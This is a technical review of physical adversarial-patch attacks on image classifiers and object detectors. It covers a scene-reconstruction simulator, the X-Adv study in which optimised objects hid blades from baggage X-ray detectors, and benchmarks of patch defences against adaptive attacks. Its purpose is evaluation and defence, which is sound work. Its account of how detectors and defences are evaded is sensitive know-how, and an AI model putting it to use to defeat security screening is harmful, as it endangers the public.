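To check the method, Yuan and Zhang reconstructed seven scenes, each with one object: three kinds of road sign, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. They printed the patches, stuck them on the real objects and took an average of about 305 photographs per scene. For each photograph, they estimated the camera's position and rendered the reconstructed scene from there. They also pasted a transformed patch into the clean rendering of that view for a third result to compare.

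The target was an image classifier, and an attack succeeded if the classifier gave the label the attacker had chosen. The table gives the success rates.

| Distance | Angle | Printed patch | Pasted patch | Reconstructed scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.22% | 57.66% | 31.71% |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
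| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 44.47% | 63.74% |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 48.96% | 47.19% | 53.40% |
| 1 to 3 m | 45° or more | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
| 3 m or more | Under 15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
| 3 m or more | 15° to 45° | 20.24% | 8.33% | 34.79% |
| All photographs | | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

The average absolute error across the eight ranges is about 19 percentage points for pasting and 6 for the reconstruction. The errors in the last row are smaller, at 6.5 points for pasting and almost zero for the reconstruction, partly because overestimates in some ranges cancel underestimates in others.

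Pasting is least accurate close up and beyond 45 degrees. The printed patch succeeded in 0.19% of those photographs, probably one success in about 530, while the pasted patch succeeded in 59.85%. Yuan and Zhang explain that pasting can preserve the patch's face-on appearance at angles where a real sticker would lose it. In six of the other seven ranges, pasting gave too low a success rate. An underestimate is more dangerous in a safety test than an overestimate, because it can lead a tester to approve a system that a printed patch would defeat.

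The reconstruction estimated the success rate to within about 5 points in every range up to 3 m. Beyond 3 m, it overestimated the rate by 17 points face-on and 15 points at an angle, and pasting was more accurate. Yuan and Zhang suggest that small errors in the model or the estimated camera position matter more at a distance because the object covers fewer pixels.

At 45 degrees or more, the printed patch in the table almost never worked from under 1 m but worked better from 1 to 3 m than in any other range. This is hard to explain by geometry. The table pools seven objects, and if photographs of different objects dominate different ranges, some of the apparent effect of distance is a difference between objects. Separate rates for each object would show whether this is so.

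Yuan and Zhang summarise the agreement as "consistency", which is 1 minus the absolute difference between two success rates. The overall consistency is 99.30% for the reconstruction and 93.54% for pasting. This measure is lenient, because a simulator that always returned "attack failed" would score about 80% in the last range, where the reconstruction scores 85%. It also compares totals, not individual views, so a printed patch that worked only from the left and a rendered one that worked only from the right could have a consistency of 100%.

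### Where the patches worked

Yuan and Zhang then applied the method to 28 driving scenes with traffic signs from the Waymo dataset and 59 scenes from CO3D, a collection of footage taken around everyday objects such as benches and suitcases. They rendered 2,457 views per scene, about 214,000 in total, compared with roughly 2,100 photographs in the physical check.

The 2,457 views cover only part of the possible conditions. They come from varying the nine parts of a viewing condition one at a time, with 91 values for each part and three noisy variants of each value. A tester therefore learns little from them about combinations, such as a camera that is both far away and off to one side. A grid of combinations with just five values for each part would need almost two million views per scene.

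In the object scenes, attacks succeeded mostly near the anchor view. The success rate of patches meant to produce a chosen label dropped sharply as the camera moved around the object, backed away or shifted the object within the frame. Rolling the camera mattered less because it leaves the patch's shape and size nearly unchanged. Hiding attacks on detectors worked over a wider range of views, but their attack gain also fell under larger changes in view.

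In the driving scenes, the gain fell faster and the envelopes were lopsided. A car passes a roadside sign on one side, so moving the camera one way from the anchor view may show more of the sign, while moving it the other way makes the sign look narrower or pushes it out of the picture. A tester who measured only one direction and assumed the other matched would get the envelope wrong.

The two detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, also differed under the same changes of view. Yuan and Zhang suggest, but did not test, that YOLOv8 depends more on local texture, while RT-DETR (a transformer-based detector) uses more of the surrounding scene. Whatever the cause, testers cannot assume that an envelope measured on one detector holds for another, even if the patch succeeds against both in the anchor view.

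Larger patches succeeded more often, but they still failed at steep angles and unfavourable distances. Round and square patches had similar envelopes.

Yuan and Zhang also varied how they computed the patch, but only for attacks that aim at a chosen label. Without EOT, the patch almost never worked once the view changed. Small random changes during optimisation, with rotations of up to 5 degrees, helped slightly. Larger ones, with rotations of up to 20 degrees, enlarged the envelope a great deal, but going up to 30 degrees brought no consistent further gain. The stronger settings also averaged over more images at each step, so the range of the changes was not the only difference. Nearly all the benefit came from geometric changes such as rotation, scaling and perspective. With only blur and noise, or only reduced camera quality, the success rate stayed close to zero under most conditions.

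The smoothness term helped a little in some views, and the printability term made almost no difference. The printability result is weak evidence about printed patches because no printer was involved. The software copies the patch's colours from the digital image into the model, so even colours that no ink can reproduce appear there unchanged.

The envelopes are also small partly because Yuan and Zhang computed each patch from a single view of a single scene. When they moved a patch to the same kind of object in another scene, its success rate fell almost to the rate with no patch. Thys and colleagues optimised one patch over a collection of photographs, and it worked on people it had not been fitted to. An attacker with many views of the target could probably make a patch with a larger envelope, so a small envelope for one patch does not show that the detector is safe.

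### Checking a simulator before relying on it

A simulator has to agree with matched physical trials in each range of conditions where a tester will use it. Yuan and Zhang partly follow this rule by basing their main conclusions on near and medium distances, where agreement was best. But they express distance in the large study as a multiple of the anchor distance, not in metres. Errors in the physical check were largest beyond 3 m, and a traffic sign seen from a car is normally farther away than that. The number of pixels the sign covers may matter more than its distance, but their effects were not separated in the check.

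The physical check also used a classifier and attacks aimed at a chosen label. The hiding results depend on the reconstruction reproducing a detector's misses, which the check did not test. To rely on simulated miss rates, a tester would need matched physical and simulated trials with the same detector at its alarm threshold.

Testers can first compare the detector's miss rates in real photographs and in renderings from the same positions, without any patch. If it misses 5% of objects in the photographs and 20% in the renderings, the renderings are already harder for it, and miss rates from patched renderings should not be read as physical miss rates. Testers can then repeat the comparison with a control patch, followed by the optimised patch.

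For the optimised patch, the tester should compare individual views as well as totals. Suppose there are 100 matched views in one range, with these results:

| | Rendered patch succeeds | Rendered patch fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Printed patch succeeds** | 25 | 15 |
| **Printed patch fails** | 17 | 43 |

The printed patch succeeds in 40 views and the rendered one in 42, but their results disagree in 32 views. The simulator might therefore be good enough to estimate the average success rate in this range, but not to show which views are dangerous. Even the average is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the 2-point difference runs from about −9 to +13 points if the views are independent. Photographs taken a step apart are not independent, so the real uncertainty is greater.

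Matched trials are expensive, but they don't have to cover every view the simulator renders. A tester can use the simulator to find the conditions where a patch works best, then print the patch and test it under those conditions. Some physical trials should also cover conditions where the patch fails in simulation. Otherwise, testers would miss errors like the underestimates from pasting.

AdvScene covers only flat patches fixed to surfaces in mostly static scenes. It leaves out attacks that change an object's shape. Yuan and Zhang list lighting changes, shadows, motion blur, reflections, printing faults and sensor-specific processing among the effects they did not study. AdvScene also works only with visible light. The model records how surfaces look from outside, not what is inside a closed bag or how much X-ray radiation the contents absorb.

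## Why X-ray scanners need a different test

A baggage scanner measures how much of an X-ray beam passes through the bag, so its image depends on the material and thickness of the contents and almost not at all on their surface colour. A printed patch is therefore the wrong test item, and testers have to use physical objects inside the bag.

### From a beam to a pixel

A thin slice of material removes a fixed fraction of the X-rays that reach it. For a slice of thickness Δx,

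ΔI / I = −μ · Δx

Here I is the intensity of the beam and μ is the attenuation coefficient, which depends on the material's density, the elements it contains and the energy of the X-rays. A thick object is a stack of thin slices, and adding up their effects gives the attenuation law:

I = I₀ · exp(−μx)

I₀ is the intensity before the beam enters the object, and x is the object's thickness. If μ is 0.5 per centimetre, the first centimetre lets through exp(−0.5), or 61%, of the beam. The second lets through 61% of what is left, so 2 cm lets through 37% of the original beam.

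Suppose a printed layer of ink is 2 micrometres thick (0.0002 cm) and absorbs X-rays as strongly as the material discussed above. In the same formula, μx is then 0.0001, so the ink removes 0.01% of the beam. An image with 256 brightness levels has steps of about 0.4% of its full range, so the ink changes the brightness by about a fortieth of one step. An ink that absorbed ten times as strongly would still change it by only a quarter of a step. The paper is much thicker and absorbs more, but it absorbs the same amount under every colour, so it doesn't carry the pattern either.

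*X-Adv*, the main published study of physical attacks on baggage detectors, also starts from the fact that scanning removes most colour and texture, so a pattern that depends on them stops working. Attacks on scanners therefore don't rely on printed patterns, and the problems with printers and room lighting in the camera experiments don't arise.

The optimisation method still works in principle. The attenuation law is a smooth function, so software can compute derivatives through a simulated scan, just as it does through a simulated printed sheet. However, an object in a bag can only remove more of the beam, whereas a patch on a shirt replaces what the camera would have seen there and can be lighter or darker.

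### Overlapping objects

When a beam passes through several objects, the exponents add up:

I = I₀ · exp(−(μ₁x₁ + μ₂x₂ + …))

If one object lets through 37% of the beam and another lets through 50%, the two together let through about 18%. The order makes no difference, so the pixel doesn't show which object was on top. *BGM* (2024), a paper on training detectors for prohibited items, notes that a pixel in an X-ray image represents several overlapping items, whereas a pixel in a photograph normally shows one. It also says that untrained people find prohibited items hard to spot in X-ray images.

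This affects anyone who uses software to add test objects to existing scans. Mixup, a common way to create extra training images, blends two pictures as if each were partly transparent. An equal blend of the two objects above would have a brightness of about 43%, while a real scanner would measure 18%. *BGM* calls such blends seriously implausible, because an object's transparency in an X-ray image depends on its material and thickness. A simulated test has to multiply the transmitted shares before the scanner's software turns the measurements into colours.

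### Two energies and false colours

A single beam measures only the product μx, so a thick piece of a weakly absorbing material can look identical to a thin piece of a strongly absorbing one. Most baggage scanners tell them apart by measuring at two energies, because μ changes with energy by an amount that depends on the material.

Suppose material A has a μ of 0.6 per centimetre at low energy and 0.4 at high energy, while material B has 3.0 and 1.0. The last column below shows μx at low energy divided by μx at high energy.

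| In the path of the beam | Let through, high energy | Let through, low energy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm of A | 45% | 30% | 1.5 |
| 4 cm of A | 20% | 9% | 1.5 |
| 0.8 cm of B | 45% | 9% | 3.0 |
| 2 cm of A and 0.8 cm of B | 20% | 3% | 2.25 |

At high energy alone, 2 cm of A and 0.8 cm of B have the same brightness. The ratio distinguishes them, and ideally it stays the same at any thickness. Real beams contain a spread of energies, so in practice it drifts a little as thickness changes. The method is limited where the two materials overlap, as in the last row, because the ratio there matches neither one.

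The scanner's software then turns each pair of measurements into a colour. Cani, Diou and colleagues (2025) describe this in *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* as a look-up table that assigns colours to types of material. Typically, organic substances such as clothes and plastics appear orange, metals blue and mixtures green. The colours are meant to help human screeners, but most research detectors also take the coloured picture as input. Hossain, Mahin and colleagues (2026) write in *CRaFT-XDet* that most methods treat the two energy measurements as if they were an ordinary colour photograph.

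A detector trained on one scanner's images learns that scanner's colours as well as the objects. In *Evaluating the Transferability and Adversarial Discrimination of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), Gaus, Bhowmik and colleagues report an mAP of 0.87 when testing detectors across scanners, so changing scanners need not make a detector fail. They also used a firearms dataset that they call adversarial, but they scored it by false positives, so it measures how often the detector raises a false alarm, not whether someone can hide a gun from it.

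### One view or many

A conventional scanner sends its beam through the bag in one direction and produces a flat image, called a projection. A computed tomography (CT) scanner takes measurements from many directions and calculates how strongly each small block of the bag, called a voxel, absorbs X-rays.

A bag made of four blocks shows why the number of beam directions matters. Suppose the top two blocks have attenuations of 1 and 2, and the bottom two have 2 and 1. Vertical beams measure the total of each column, which is 3 and 3. A second bag with 2 and 1 on top and 1 and 2 below gives the same totals. Horizontal beams can't distinguish the bags either, because the rows of both also add up to 3 and 3. A diagonal beam through the top-left and bottom-right blocks measures 2 in the first bag and 4 in the second. With that extra measurement, the software can work out all four values.

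In a projection, an object at the top of a bag and another at the bottom can occupy the same pixels, and turning the bag onto its side changes which objects overlap. In a CT volume, each object has its own voxels. Attack results on one type of image therefore don't carry over to the other. The extra information in CT might make hiding an item harder, but CT detectors are also learned networks and may not use that information well.

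Both CT scanners and flat-image X-ray scanners are in service. *On the Evaluation of Prohibited Item Classification and Detection* (Wang and Bhowmik, 2020) describes CT as widely used for aviation security. Cani and colleagues, who also consider places such as stadiums, post offices and government buildings, write that the vast majority of working X-ray equipment still produces flat images, because CT is slower and much more expensive. They add that people still do most of the inspection.

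Detectors for CT have a shorter published record than detectors for flat images. Wang and Bhowmik describe their work as the first use of a 3D convolutional network on baggage CT for security screening. Their best detectors reached an mAP of about 76% for bottles and 88% for handguns. Those results are now six years old.

Some CT software classifies small neighbourhoods of voxels without using the shapes of objects. *Automated Threat Recognition For Aviation Security Applications*, a report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes such software and says that guidelines of the US Department of Homeland Security and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) prohibit using a threat's shape as a criterion. Such software would need its own test, because attacks on object detectors exploit the way those detectors recognise objects.

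### The 2023 experiment

Liu, Guo and colleagues presented *X-Adv* at the USENIX Security conference in 2023. They optimised objects in simulation, had them manufactured, and packed them in containers with prohibited items and everyday belongings. They then put the containers through a commercial scanner of a type used at stations and airports, and collected 80 images that included the added objects.

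The researchers ran three detectors on these images to find four kinds of blade. Faster R-CNN is the general-purpose detector used in the camera experiments. DOAM (2020) and LIM (2021) are research detectors designed for X-ray images. The table gives each detector's mAP, with an IoU of at least 0.5 required for a match.

| Condition | DOAM | Faster R-CNN | LIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added objects | 91.35% | 95.35% | 96.20% |
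| Simulated objects | 30.28% | 27.18% | 29.56% |
| Real objects, placed where the method chose | 33.16% | 24.67% | 29.46% |
| Real objects, moved or turned slightly | 50.97% | 57.38% | 51.38% |
| Real objects, placed at random | 76.17% | 75.57% | 77.26% |

Small shifts in placement restored between 31% and 46% of the lost mAP, and random placement restored nearly three quarters of it. The third row probably overstates what an attacker could reliably achieve, because a passenger can choose how to pack a bag but can't stop its contents from moving on the way to the scanner. The last row probably understates it, since nobody trying to hide something would pack at random. The row in between may be closest to a real attempt, although the researchers chose the size of the shifts without measuring how far things move in real luggage.

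None of these conditions included turning the whole bag onto another side, which would change every overlap in the projection. The published figures don't show whether the attack would still work then.

The real objects worked about as well as the simulated ones. The paper concludes that the physical attack was weaker, but that holds only for DOAM. For LIM the two results are almost identical, and for Faster R-CNN the real objects lowered mAP slightly more. Patches meant for cameras often lose much more of their effect when they are printed and photographed. One likely reason is that a scanner supplies its own radiation and views every bag from the same direction at about the same distance, so there is less for a simulation to get wrong. If other scanners behave the same way, testers could safely do more of their work in simulation than they can with cameras, but 80 images and one scanner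 are limited evidence for that.

The paper also describes a larger set of scans made on the same type of scanner. For each of 210 packed containers, the researchers took one scan without added objects and four at increasing levels of attack. DOAM's mAP was 91.74% without added objects and 72.98%, 50.10%, 30.83% and 27.50% at the four levels. The drop at the higher levels is similar to the one in the smaller test, so the earlier result was not peculiar to those 80 images. But the same team made both sets, so the second is not an independent replication.

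### Mislabelled items and missed items

The main attack in *X-Adv* aimed to make the detector give wrong labels, and any wrong label counted as a success. But the detectors in the physical test had only four classes, all of them blades. If a detector drew a box around a folding knife and labeled it scissors, the error would lower mAP, but a checkpoint would still stop the bag. An mAP of 33.16% therefore does not mean that two thirds of the blades got past the detector.

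The researchers also tried a hiding attack, designed to make the detector treat the item as background. They compared the two attacks digitally, using DOAM on OPIXray, a public set of scans that mainly show knives. They counted an item as missed if the detector didn't find it with at least 0.8 confidence.

| Aim of the attack | mAP | Missed items |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 23.05% | 1,274 |
| Hiding | 38.82% | 1,632 |

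The attack aimed at hiding objects caused 28% more misses than the attack aimed at wrong labels, although the wrong-label attack looks much stronger by mAP. The researchers explain that the wrong-label attack produced many confident false boxes, which lowered precision and therefore mAP. The hiding attack produced fewer false boxes, which helps an attacker because a false box is a reason to look at the bag.

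This real case shows the same weakness in average precision as the invented knife example. A tester who ranked these attacks by mAP would choose the wrong one for a checkpoint. The threshold of 0.8 is high, though, and a system with a lower one might have reported some of the items counted as missed.

In its physical test, the paper uses scanned images to test the attack aimed at wrong labels and summarises the results by mAP. For these images, it reports neither a miss rate at an alarm threshold nor the number of bags that would have passed with no alarm, which is the figure that matters most for alarm-only screening.

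The averages also hide large differences between items. When the objects were placed where the method chose, DOAM's average precision fell from 84.17% to 66.33% for one kind of blade and from 83.18% to 3.46% for another. For Faster R-CNN, a different kind was affected most. If the 80 images were divided evenly, each kind had 20, so a single blade could change recall for its class by five percentage points. The same manufactured objects also appeared in more than one image, so the images are less independent than their number suggests.

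### Ordinary objects as a control

Adding any object to a bag makes its X-ray image harder to read, so a fair test has to compare the optimised objects with ordinary ones that absorb a similar amount of radiation, just as a patch test needs a control patch.

*X-Adv* has such a control in its digital tests, where some objects kept their starting shape and were not optimised. These are the results on OPIXray, with each attack computed on the detector under test.

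| Detector | No added objects | Objects without optimisation | Optimised objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 72.23% | 61.46% | 19.20% |
| Faster R-CNN | 64.92% | 53.05% | 23.33% |
| DOAM | 74.02% | 67.79% | 23.05% |
| LIM | 73.07% | 66.44% | 22.46% |

The objects without optimisation account for 12% to 29% of the total drop in mAP, depending on the detector. On HiXray, a second public dataset, they account for 21% to 38%. Optimisation therefore caused most of the drop in these digital tests.

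The physical tests have no such control. The main results, the extra results in the appendix and the larger set of scans all lack a scan with ordinary objects added, and the "clean" condition is the bag with nothing added. It is therefore unknown how much of the fall from 91.35% to 33.16% came from the optimised design and how much from extra clutter. The digital control suggests that clutter played a minor part, but it used different images and different versions of the detectors.

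Random placement doesn't fill the gap, because that test reused the optimised objects. With the same objects in the bag, DOAM's mAP was 43 points higher when their positions were random, so the mere presence of clutter cannot explain that part of the drop. But an ordinary object in a carefully chosen position might also lower mAP a lot, and the physical results don't show by how much.

Simple shielding is another possible explanation. A thick enough absorber hides whatever is behind it without deceiving the network, though it also leaves a dark area that gives a screener a reason to open the bag. *X-Adv* aims to exclude this effect, but the placement rule in its appendix still allows some covering. Testing a control object of equal absorption in the same place would show how much shielding contributed.

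A control also reveals a detector's existing faults. On HiXray, one class of item had an average precision close to zero with nothing added. The attack gain for that class would also be about zero, even though the detector was practically useless on it.

### The scanner and the software under test

*X-Adv* tested its attack on images from a commercial X-ray scanner, but the researchers could not use the scanner's own detection software, which is a trade secret. They ran their own detectors on the images instead and treated Faster R-CNN as a stand-in for the commercial software. The introduction's claim of a successful attack on a commercial X-ray security inspection system therefore goes further than this experiment supports. It is unknown whether the software in approved products has the same weakness.

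The detectors also had an easier, narrower job than a checkpoint system. For the physical test, the researchers trained them on 4,537 scans of containers packed with belongings from their own staff and students. Every training scan contained at least one prohibited item, whereas almost every bag at an airport contains none. An operator sets the alarm threshold partly by how many false alarms the staff can handle, and nobody can work out that threshold from scans that all contain a blade.

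The attack transferred well from DOAM to Faster R-CNN. The researchers computed the physical objects on a version of DOAM, yet Faster R-CNN lost more of its mAP than DOAM did. In the digital tests on OPIXray, objects computed on DOAM reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP to 28.69%, compared with 23.33% for objects computed on Faster R-CNN itself. Transfer was weaker in the other direction, with objects computed on Faster R-CNN leaving DOAM with an mAP of 55.12%.

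These results may not hold for every other detector, because the detectors in the study were similar. They all used the same network, VGG-16, to extract image features, and they all started from weights pre-trained on the same photographs. A product built on a newer network and trained on a manufacturer's own scans might respond quite differently. An attack computed directly on that product might also do more damage than these transferred ones.

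The objects kept part of their effect on items they were not designed for. In a digital test, objects computed with HiXray, whose prohibited items include lighters and liquids, lowered DOAM's mAP on OPIXray's knives to 29.40%. Objects computed with the knives themselves lowered it to 23.05%. In a physical test on unfamiliar items, mAP was 45.52%, compared with 33.16%. A tester can't assume that an attack designed for one item won't affect the detection of others.

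The choice of attack method also mattered. Two earlier methods that the researchers adapted for comparison reduced DOAM's mAP on OPIXray to 42.04% and 56.36%. A manufacturer that tested with only the weaker one would have reported a drop of about 18 points, although a stronger attack on the same detector causes a drop of 51.

The researchers say they disclosed their results to two suppliers of X-ray inspection systems and to an airport checkpoint that uses such systems. They also say a real attacker would still find it difficult to get a prohibited item through, because human inspectors help check the luggage. Alarm-only screening removes that protection for any bag the software clears.

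### Public datasets and newer detectors

Nearly all public research on baggage detectors relies on a few sets of scans. These four are among the most common, and all consist of flat images from dual-energy scanners. The figures come from Cani and colleagues and from *X-Adv*.

| Dataset | Year | Images | Classes | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIXray | 2019 | 1,059,231 | 6 | Scans from subway stations; 0.85% contain a prohibited item |
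| OPIXray | 2020 | 8,885 | 5 | Artificially composed scans, mainly of knives, with different amounts of overlap |
| HiXray | 2021 | 45,364 | 8 | Airport scans of items such as power banks, liquids and laptops; no guns or knives |
| PIDray | 2021 | 47,677 | 12 | Items that people deliberately hid; the test images are divided into easy, hard and hidden |

SIXray most closely resembles real traffic, since more than 99% of its bags are harmless. PIDray most closely resembles an attempt to hide something, because its makers deliberately concealed the items. But they hid the items from view without trying to fool a particular network, and a detector that does well on such images can still fail against objects optimised to exploit it. Of the 15 public datasets for baggage and package inspection that Cani and colleagues list, they describe only the one released with *X-Adv* as containing adversarial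 objects.

Scores on these datasets are hard to compare. Cani and colleagues found that papers often use different parts of the same dataset, split it differently into training and test images, or compute mAP in different ways without saying so. They therefore ran ten detectors on six datasets under one protocol and published the code and trained models. Those models would be a convenient starting point for a broader adversarial test because anyone can compute attacks on them directly.

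Detectors have improved since the ones in the 2023 experiment. Hossain and colleagues report an mAP of 93.89% on SIXray when a match needs an IoU of 0.5, and 80.21% when they average over stricter overlaps. When the detector only had to find threats without naming them, its recall was 93.92%, so it missed about 6% of them even without an attack. The researchers were evaluating their own system, and they trained and tested it on images from the same dataset. They also report good results on OPIXray and HiXray without retraining, but HiXray has no guns or knives, so its results don't show how well the detector would find weapons elsewhere.

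Progress on deliberately hidden items is slower. In *DERA*, Michael, Alansari and colleagues (2026) added information about object edges to a recent detector and raised its average precision on PIDray by 3.1 points. They note that small and thin items remain particularly difficult to detect and that missed detections are strongly associated with small size. *X-Adv* found a similar pattern under attack. Average precision stayed above 94% for laptops, which fill much of the image, but fell to a few per cent for some smaller items on HiXray.

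High scores on ordinary scans don't show whether a detector withstands an attack. In the physical test, Faster R-CNN had a higher mAP than DOAM when no objects were added (95.35% against 91.35%), but a lower mAP when the objects were in their chosen places (24.67% against 33.16%).

### Replications, CT and body scanners

No independent replication of the physical experiment seems to have appeared by early October 2026, and Hossain and colleagues still cite *X-Adv* when they describe the danger from physical attacks. No published study seems to have tested adversarial objects against a learned detector for baggage CT either. Manufacturers and security agencies have good reasons to keep such tests private, so the lack of publications is only weak evidence that nobody has done them. But it leaves outside evaluators with no public attack result for CT and only one team's physical results for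 flat images.

Dorje, Madden and colleagues (2026) studied body scanners in *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks*. They found that interference could alter the reconstructed image in simulations based on measured signals, but they did not test a deployed scanner or a learned detector.

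## Retesting after a defence is added

A manufacturer whose detector fails a patch test will probably add a defence and ask for another test. If the tester reuses the old patches and the result improves, the defence may have removed the weakness, or it may only stop patterns computed before it was added. To find out which, the tester has to use an adaptive attack, meaning one recomputed against the detector and the defence together.

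### What each defence assumes about the patch

Adversarial training puts attacks into the training images. An inner loop first looks for a patch δ that makes the detector's loss L large, and the training then adjusts the weights θ to cope with it:

minimise over θ: E( max over δ of L( f(x with δ; θ), y ) )

Here f is the detector, x is a training image, y is the list of correct boxes, and E is the average over the images. The detector learns only from the patches the inner loop finds, so the method relies on future patches being similar enough to these in size, strength and position.

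Masking defences clean the image before it reaches the detector and leave the detector unchanged. A separate program, the masker, marks the pixels that seem to belong to a patch and blanks or smooths them. Each masker looks for a feature that patches are assumed to share.

| Defence | Clue that a region is a patch |
|---|---|
| LGS | Neighbouring pixels differ sharply |
| Jedi | The region has high entropy, so its pixels are hard to predict |
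| Zmask | The region causes unusually strong activity inside the network |
| SAC, Ad-YOLO, NAPGuard | A network trained on example patches recognises it |
| PAD | The region doesn't belong with its surroundings, judging by a large segmentation model |
| NutNet, DIFFender | The region doesn't fit a generative model's idea of a normal image |

Certified defences come with a proof that covers every possible pattern, provided that the patches stay within a stated size and number.

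### A masker that passes and then fails

Suppose a masker gives each region of an image a suspicion score from 0 to 1 and blanks every region that scores above 0.5. The detector's alarm threshold is 0.4. Without the masker, an old patch lowers a person's detection score from 0.9 to 0.1. With it, the patch gets a suspicion score of 0.95 and is blanked, the detector gives the person a score of 0.8, and the alarm sounds. The tester tries a hundred other old patches, and they all fail the same way.

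An attacker who knows about the masker adds its suspicion score S to the loss:

L = OBJ + γ · S

The weight γ sets how much evading the masker counts in the attacker's loss. With γ = 1, the old patch has a loss of 0.1 + 0.95 = 1.05. The optimisation finds a smoother pattern that lowers the person's score only to 0.3 but has a suspicion score of 0.4, for a loss of 0.7. This patch would be weaker than the old one if there were no masker, but it works better here because the masker doesn't remove it and 0.3 is still below the alarm threshold.

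A library of old patches, however large, can't reveal this failure, because nobody had a reason to make the smoother pattern before the masker existed.

### The 2025 benchmark

Zheng and colleagues compared 11 defences, nine of them empirical (tested but not proven) and two certified. They used 13 attack methods to compute patches against 11 detectors. Some patches were meant to hide people and others to create false detections. For the main comparison, they computed each patch against a detector with no defence and pasted it into photographs. They measured the average precision (AP) for people, the attack success rate, the time per image, and how closely the defences' masks matched the real patches.

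Without a defence, AP under the hiding attacks averaged 30.74%. NutNet raised it to 76.53%, with PAD and NAPGuard less than a percentage point behind, and LGS raised it to 71.58%. The other five empirical defences raised it to between 56% and 63%. PAD took about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for a conveyor belt.

How accurately a defence located patches was a poor guide to whether the detector still found the person. NAPGuard located patches far more accurately than any other defence, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, which was only average at locating them. Many defence papers report only how often the software finds the patch. A high patch-detection rate from a supplier therefore doesn't show that the detector finds the object.

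A defence that masks patches can also erase the object itself. PAD did worse than many other defences on photographs of printed patches, because it often mistook people for patches and removed them. A masker used to screen baggage could have the same fault and remove a knife from an image with no patch in it, so the retest has to include clean images.

Zheng and colleagues also report that natural-looking patches, such as ones that resemble a dog, get past most defences, but their figures support a narrower claim. Under two methods that make such patches, SAC changed AP by less than 0.2 points and its masks hardly overlapped the patches. But these patches were weak even without a defence, leaving AP at 73.48% and 71.23%, compared with 36.57% for T-SEA, one of the strongest ordinary attacks. Zheng and colleagues give detailed results for six defences and five attacks, and a conspicuous patch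 caused the lowest AP against each defence.

Zheng and colleagues think the maskers struggle with natural-looking patches because they were trained on too few of them. Earlier researchers had attributed the difficulty to fine detail, which they supposed was closer to the surroundings in natural-looking patches, but Zheng and colleagues found little difference in fine detail between the two kinds of patch. To test their explanation, they retrained three defences on their larger dataset. AP rose by an average of 15.09 points over 21 comparisons, with gains ranging from about 3 points to 67. The largest gain was for SAC on a type of patch left out of the retraining, where AP rose from 4.17% to 71.29%. Ad-YOLO gained only 4 points on the same type and reached only 22.36%.

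These improvements are large, but they were measured on patches computed without regard to the defence. The ranking also omits defences published after the benchmark, such as *AntiStyler* (2026), which tries to remove a patch's "style".

### When the attacker knows about the defence

Zheng and colleagues then ran adaptive attacks and found they could "substantially bypass existing defenses". SAC was easy to bypass, while PAD held up relatively well. They offer two kinds of explanation for the differences, one much more reassuring than the other.

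Jedi looks for high entropy and Zmask looks for strong network activation, both of which a patch needs in order to work. An attacker can reduce either one, but the patch then hides people less well. LGS lacks this protection because an attacker can add a smoothness term to the loss and keep most of the patch's effect.

PAD and DIFFender held up for a different reason. PAD runs a large, complicated model and DIFFender adds randomness, so both are hard to differentiate through, and an attacker struggles to compute a useful gradient. This hinders only one way of attacking. An attacker can instead run the real defence forwards and substitute a smooth approximation when working backwards (BPDA), and can average over the randomness much as EOT averages over viewing angles. A defence that survived because the tester's gradient was poor may therefore fail when a later tester computes a better one.

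Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, also recomputed patches against several of these defences. Both teams used Faster R-CNN to find people, so their results can be roughly compared. The middle column gives the benchmark's average over its hiding attacks, which were computed without the defence. The last column gives the result for patches made with the method of Thys and colleagues and recomputed against each defence.

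| Defence | AP, attack ignores the defence | AP, attack recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.37% | 37.3% |
| NAPGuard | 85.81% | 47.0% |
| LGS | 80.55% | 24.1% |
| Ad-YOLO | 72.77% | 39.0% |
| Jedi | 68.08% | 64.4% |
| SAC | 65.78% | 57.1% |

The two columns come from different patches, photographs and software versions, so the difference in any one row can't be attributed solely to the attacker's knowledge of the defence. Even so, the defences rank very differently in the two columns. A buyer going by the middle column would choose NAPGuard or LGS and reject Jedi, which did best once the attacker knew about the defence. Against that attacker, LGS scored lower than the undefended detector.

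The two teams also disagree about SAC. Zheng and colleagues found it easy to bypass, but Li and colleagues found that a detector with SAC kept an AP 20 points higher than the undefended detector under attack. One team may have written a stronger attack, and a reader can't judge an attack's strength from a single score.

Li and colleagues tested ten defences that don't use adversarial training against clothing covered in an adversarial texture, and all ten failed. Average precision (AP) was 6% or lower with every defence, both for the repeating texture of Hu and colleagues and for a later one that resembles camouflage. Most of these defences assume a compact patch surrounded by ordinary image.

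Yu, Lee and colleagues (2022) described one of the ten defences in *Defending Person Detection Against Adversarial Patch Attack by using Universal Defensive Frame*. They surround each image with a fixed border pattern, which they optimise in competition with a patch so that it cancels the patch's effect. They reported that it defended well and preserved performance on clean images. In the test by Li and colleagues, AP with the border was 19.3% under attack and 69.1% on clean images, compared with 37.3% and 96.2% with no defence. The drop on clean images suggests that the border did not suit this detector, so the adaptive attack may not fully explain the low AP under attack.

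### Training on patches

PBCAT is the adversarial-training method that Li and colleagues propose. For each training image, it works as follows.

1. The software chooses a random position for a patch inside an object's box. A fixed position would let the detector use the patch as a clue to where the box is.
2. It divides the patch into 64 squares and keeps the half where a change would affect the loss most.
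3. It also adds a faint change to the whole image, of at most 4 brightness levels out of 255.
4. It updates the patch, the faint change and the detector's weights from the same gradient, so the attack adds little to the cost of each step.

Half of the objects get no patch, so the detector also learns from clean ones. The results for Faster R-CNN are below, with every attack recomputed against the detector under test. "Faint changes only" is an earlier form of adversarial training that uses no patches.

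| Images | No defence | Faint changes only | PBCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs | 96.2% | 95.9% | 95.4% |
| Patch of Thys and colleagues | 37.3% | 56.1% | 77.6% |
| Clean rendered scenes | 86.4% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
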